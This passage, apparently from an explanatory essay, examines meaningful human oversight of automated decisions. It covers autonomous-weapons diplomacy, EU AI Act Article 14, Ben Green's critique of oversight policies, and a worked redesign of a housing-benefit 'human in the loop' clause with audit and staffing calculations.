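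Under this account, giving the operator a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An officer who approves every launch based on a misleading label could fail both conditions, while a system that nobody watches could meet them. The account seems right as philosophy, and it explains why putting a human in the loop often disappoints. It is much harder to use in an inspection, because people disagree about which reasons are relevant and the conditions set no threshold. A company could also satisfy tracing on paper by naming an accountable executive who has read a summary.

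*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) proposes four properties to make the account more practical. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An inspector could check this by comparing the name on the form with the record of that person's authority and the time allotted to them.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

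States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be a treaty. The group had to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its 2025 drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the term the United States uses, with "control", the term campaigners use.

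At the end of 2025, the main positions were as follows.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Existing law is enough, and "judgment" is a better term than "control" |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and there should be no new treaty |
| India | A binding treaty is premature |
| China | Ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines narrowly |
| France and Germany | Ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest |
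| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and many others | Negotiate a binding treaty |

China's position shows how a definition can remove most of a rule's effect. It defines "unacceptable" weapons as, among other things, ones that nobody can stop once they have started. A ban on them might therefore not cover a weapon with an off switch, even if nobody would have time to press it.

In November 2025 more than 150 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that anticipated negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The review conference decides by consensus, so either country could block a treaty mandate there. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. That would probably produce a clearer rule, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join. Anyone citing the positions in the table should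 check them against the review conference's final document.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) imposes a more detailed duty of oversight on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. The Act does not cover military systems, and the EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle rules.

Providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

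- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for most companies the higher of the two is the limit.

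This is much better than "a human in the loop" because it covers the person's information and powers as well as their presence. But it doesn't set a minimum time for each decision or require evidence that overseers catch errors. An employer could give its recruiters a good manual, a short course on automation bias and an override button, and still ask them to review 400 applications a day.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of human checks for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although there are exceptions for some police and border work. This check can still fail if both people look at the same poor photograph beside the same high confidence score.

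The Act originally set Article 14 to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI that is part of regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. A company can find the date that applies to its own system in the Act's current consolidated text.

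### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such duties can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

The argument has two steps. First, people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Research shows that people working with algorithms often fail to recognise bad advice, and can introduce errors and biases when they override it. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that an official will check it, and when it harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

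Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough access to the relevant facts, enough self-control and the right intentions. On this view, the policies Green examined failed because they required a human overseer without ensuring these conditions. Green, whose proposal requires evidence that the conditions hold, could accept most of this argument.

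Another reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop*, by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), lists several others, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and slowing a process down. A judge who can't improve on an algorithm's prediction may still owe a defendant a hearing. This is a fair point, but it supports Green's demand for clarity, because if the human is there to show respect, the agency shouldn't also count that person as a safeguard against errors.

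Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes that institutions check them. The remaining disagreement is over whether an agency should wait for good evidence before it uses the algorithm or may collect that evidence afterwards. Where someone could lose their home because of a mistake, Green seems right that the evidence should come first.

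### Repairing a weak clause

Suppose a city uses software to recommend stopping people's housing benefit when it suspects fraud. The city's rule reads, "A human shall remain in the loop." An official who clicks "confirm" 300 times in a morning satisfies it. The repaired clause has five parts:

1. **Person.** A trained caseworker, whose pay and targets don't depend on how many recommendations they accept, decides each case.
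2. **Powers.** The caseworker may accept, change or reject the recommendation, or ask the claimant for evidence. Payments continue until the caseworker decides.
3. **Information.** Before deciding, the caseworker sees the claimant's file, the records that the software used and the reason for its recommendation.
4. **Time.** The city allows at least 15 minutes for each case. The software may not issue more recommendations than the caseworkers on duty can review at that rate.
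5. **Test.** Every three months, an outside auditor mixes 100 wrong recommendations and 100 right ones into the caseworkers' ordinary work. They must reject at least 90 of the wrong ones and accept at least 90 of the right ones. If they fail, the city stops using the recommendations until they pass a new test.

The second part determines what happens if nobody acts. Under the original wording, the city could have stopped the payment first and had a human review it later. Here, a delay costs the city money but doesn't leave the claimant without rent money. In a nuclear plant or a moving car, waiting may be dangerous, so the clause would need to name a safe action for the machine to take by itself. The time-budget test would also replace the fixed 15 minutes.

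The fifth part needs both correct and wrong recommendations, because a caseworker who rejected everything would find all the wrong ones. The pass mark also has to allow for luck. Caseworkers who catch 95% of errors have about a 99% chance of rejecting at least 90 out of 100, while those who catch only 80% have less than a 1% chance. These figures treat the cases as independent, so the auditor should spread the cases across the whole staff. The auditor can use disguised copies of old cases, including some where the software made a real mistake, so that nobody's benefit depends on the test.

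An agency could comply with the rule and still weaken the test by choosing easy errors or warning caseworkers that the auditor has arrived, so the auditor has to come from outside the agency and control the timing. The 15-minute figure is a guess until the city has watched caseworkers handle real files.

With the time requirement, the city can calculate how many caseworkers it needs before it buys anything. If the software issues 600 recommendations a week, reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 150 hours. A caseworker with 30 hours a week for reviews can handle 120 cases, so the city needs five caseworkers. If it has only two, they would have six minutes per case to review all 600, so the clause would limit the software to 240 recommendations a week.
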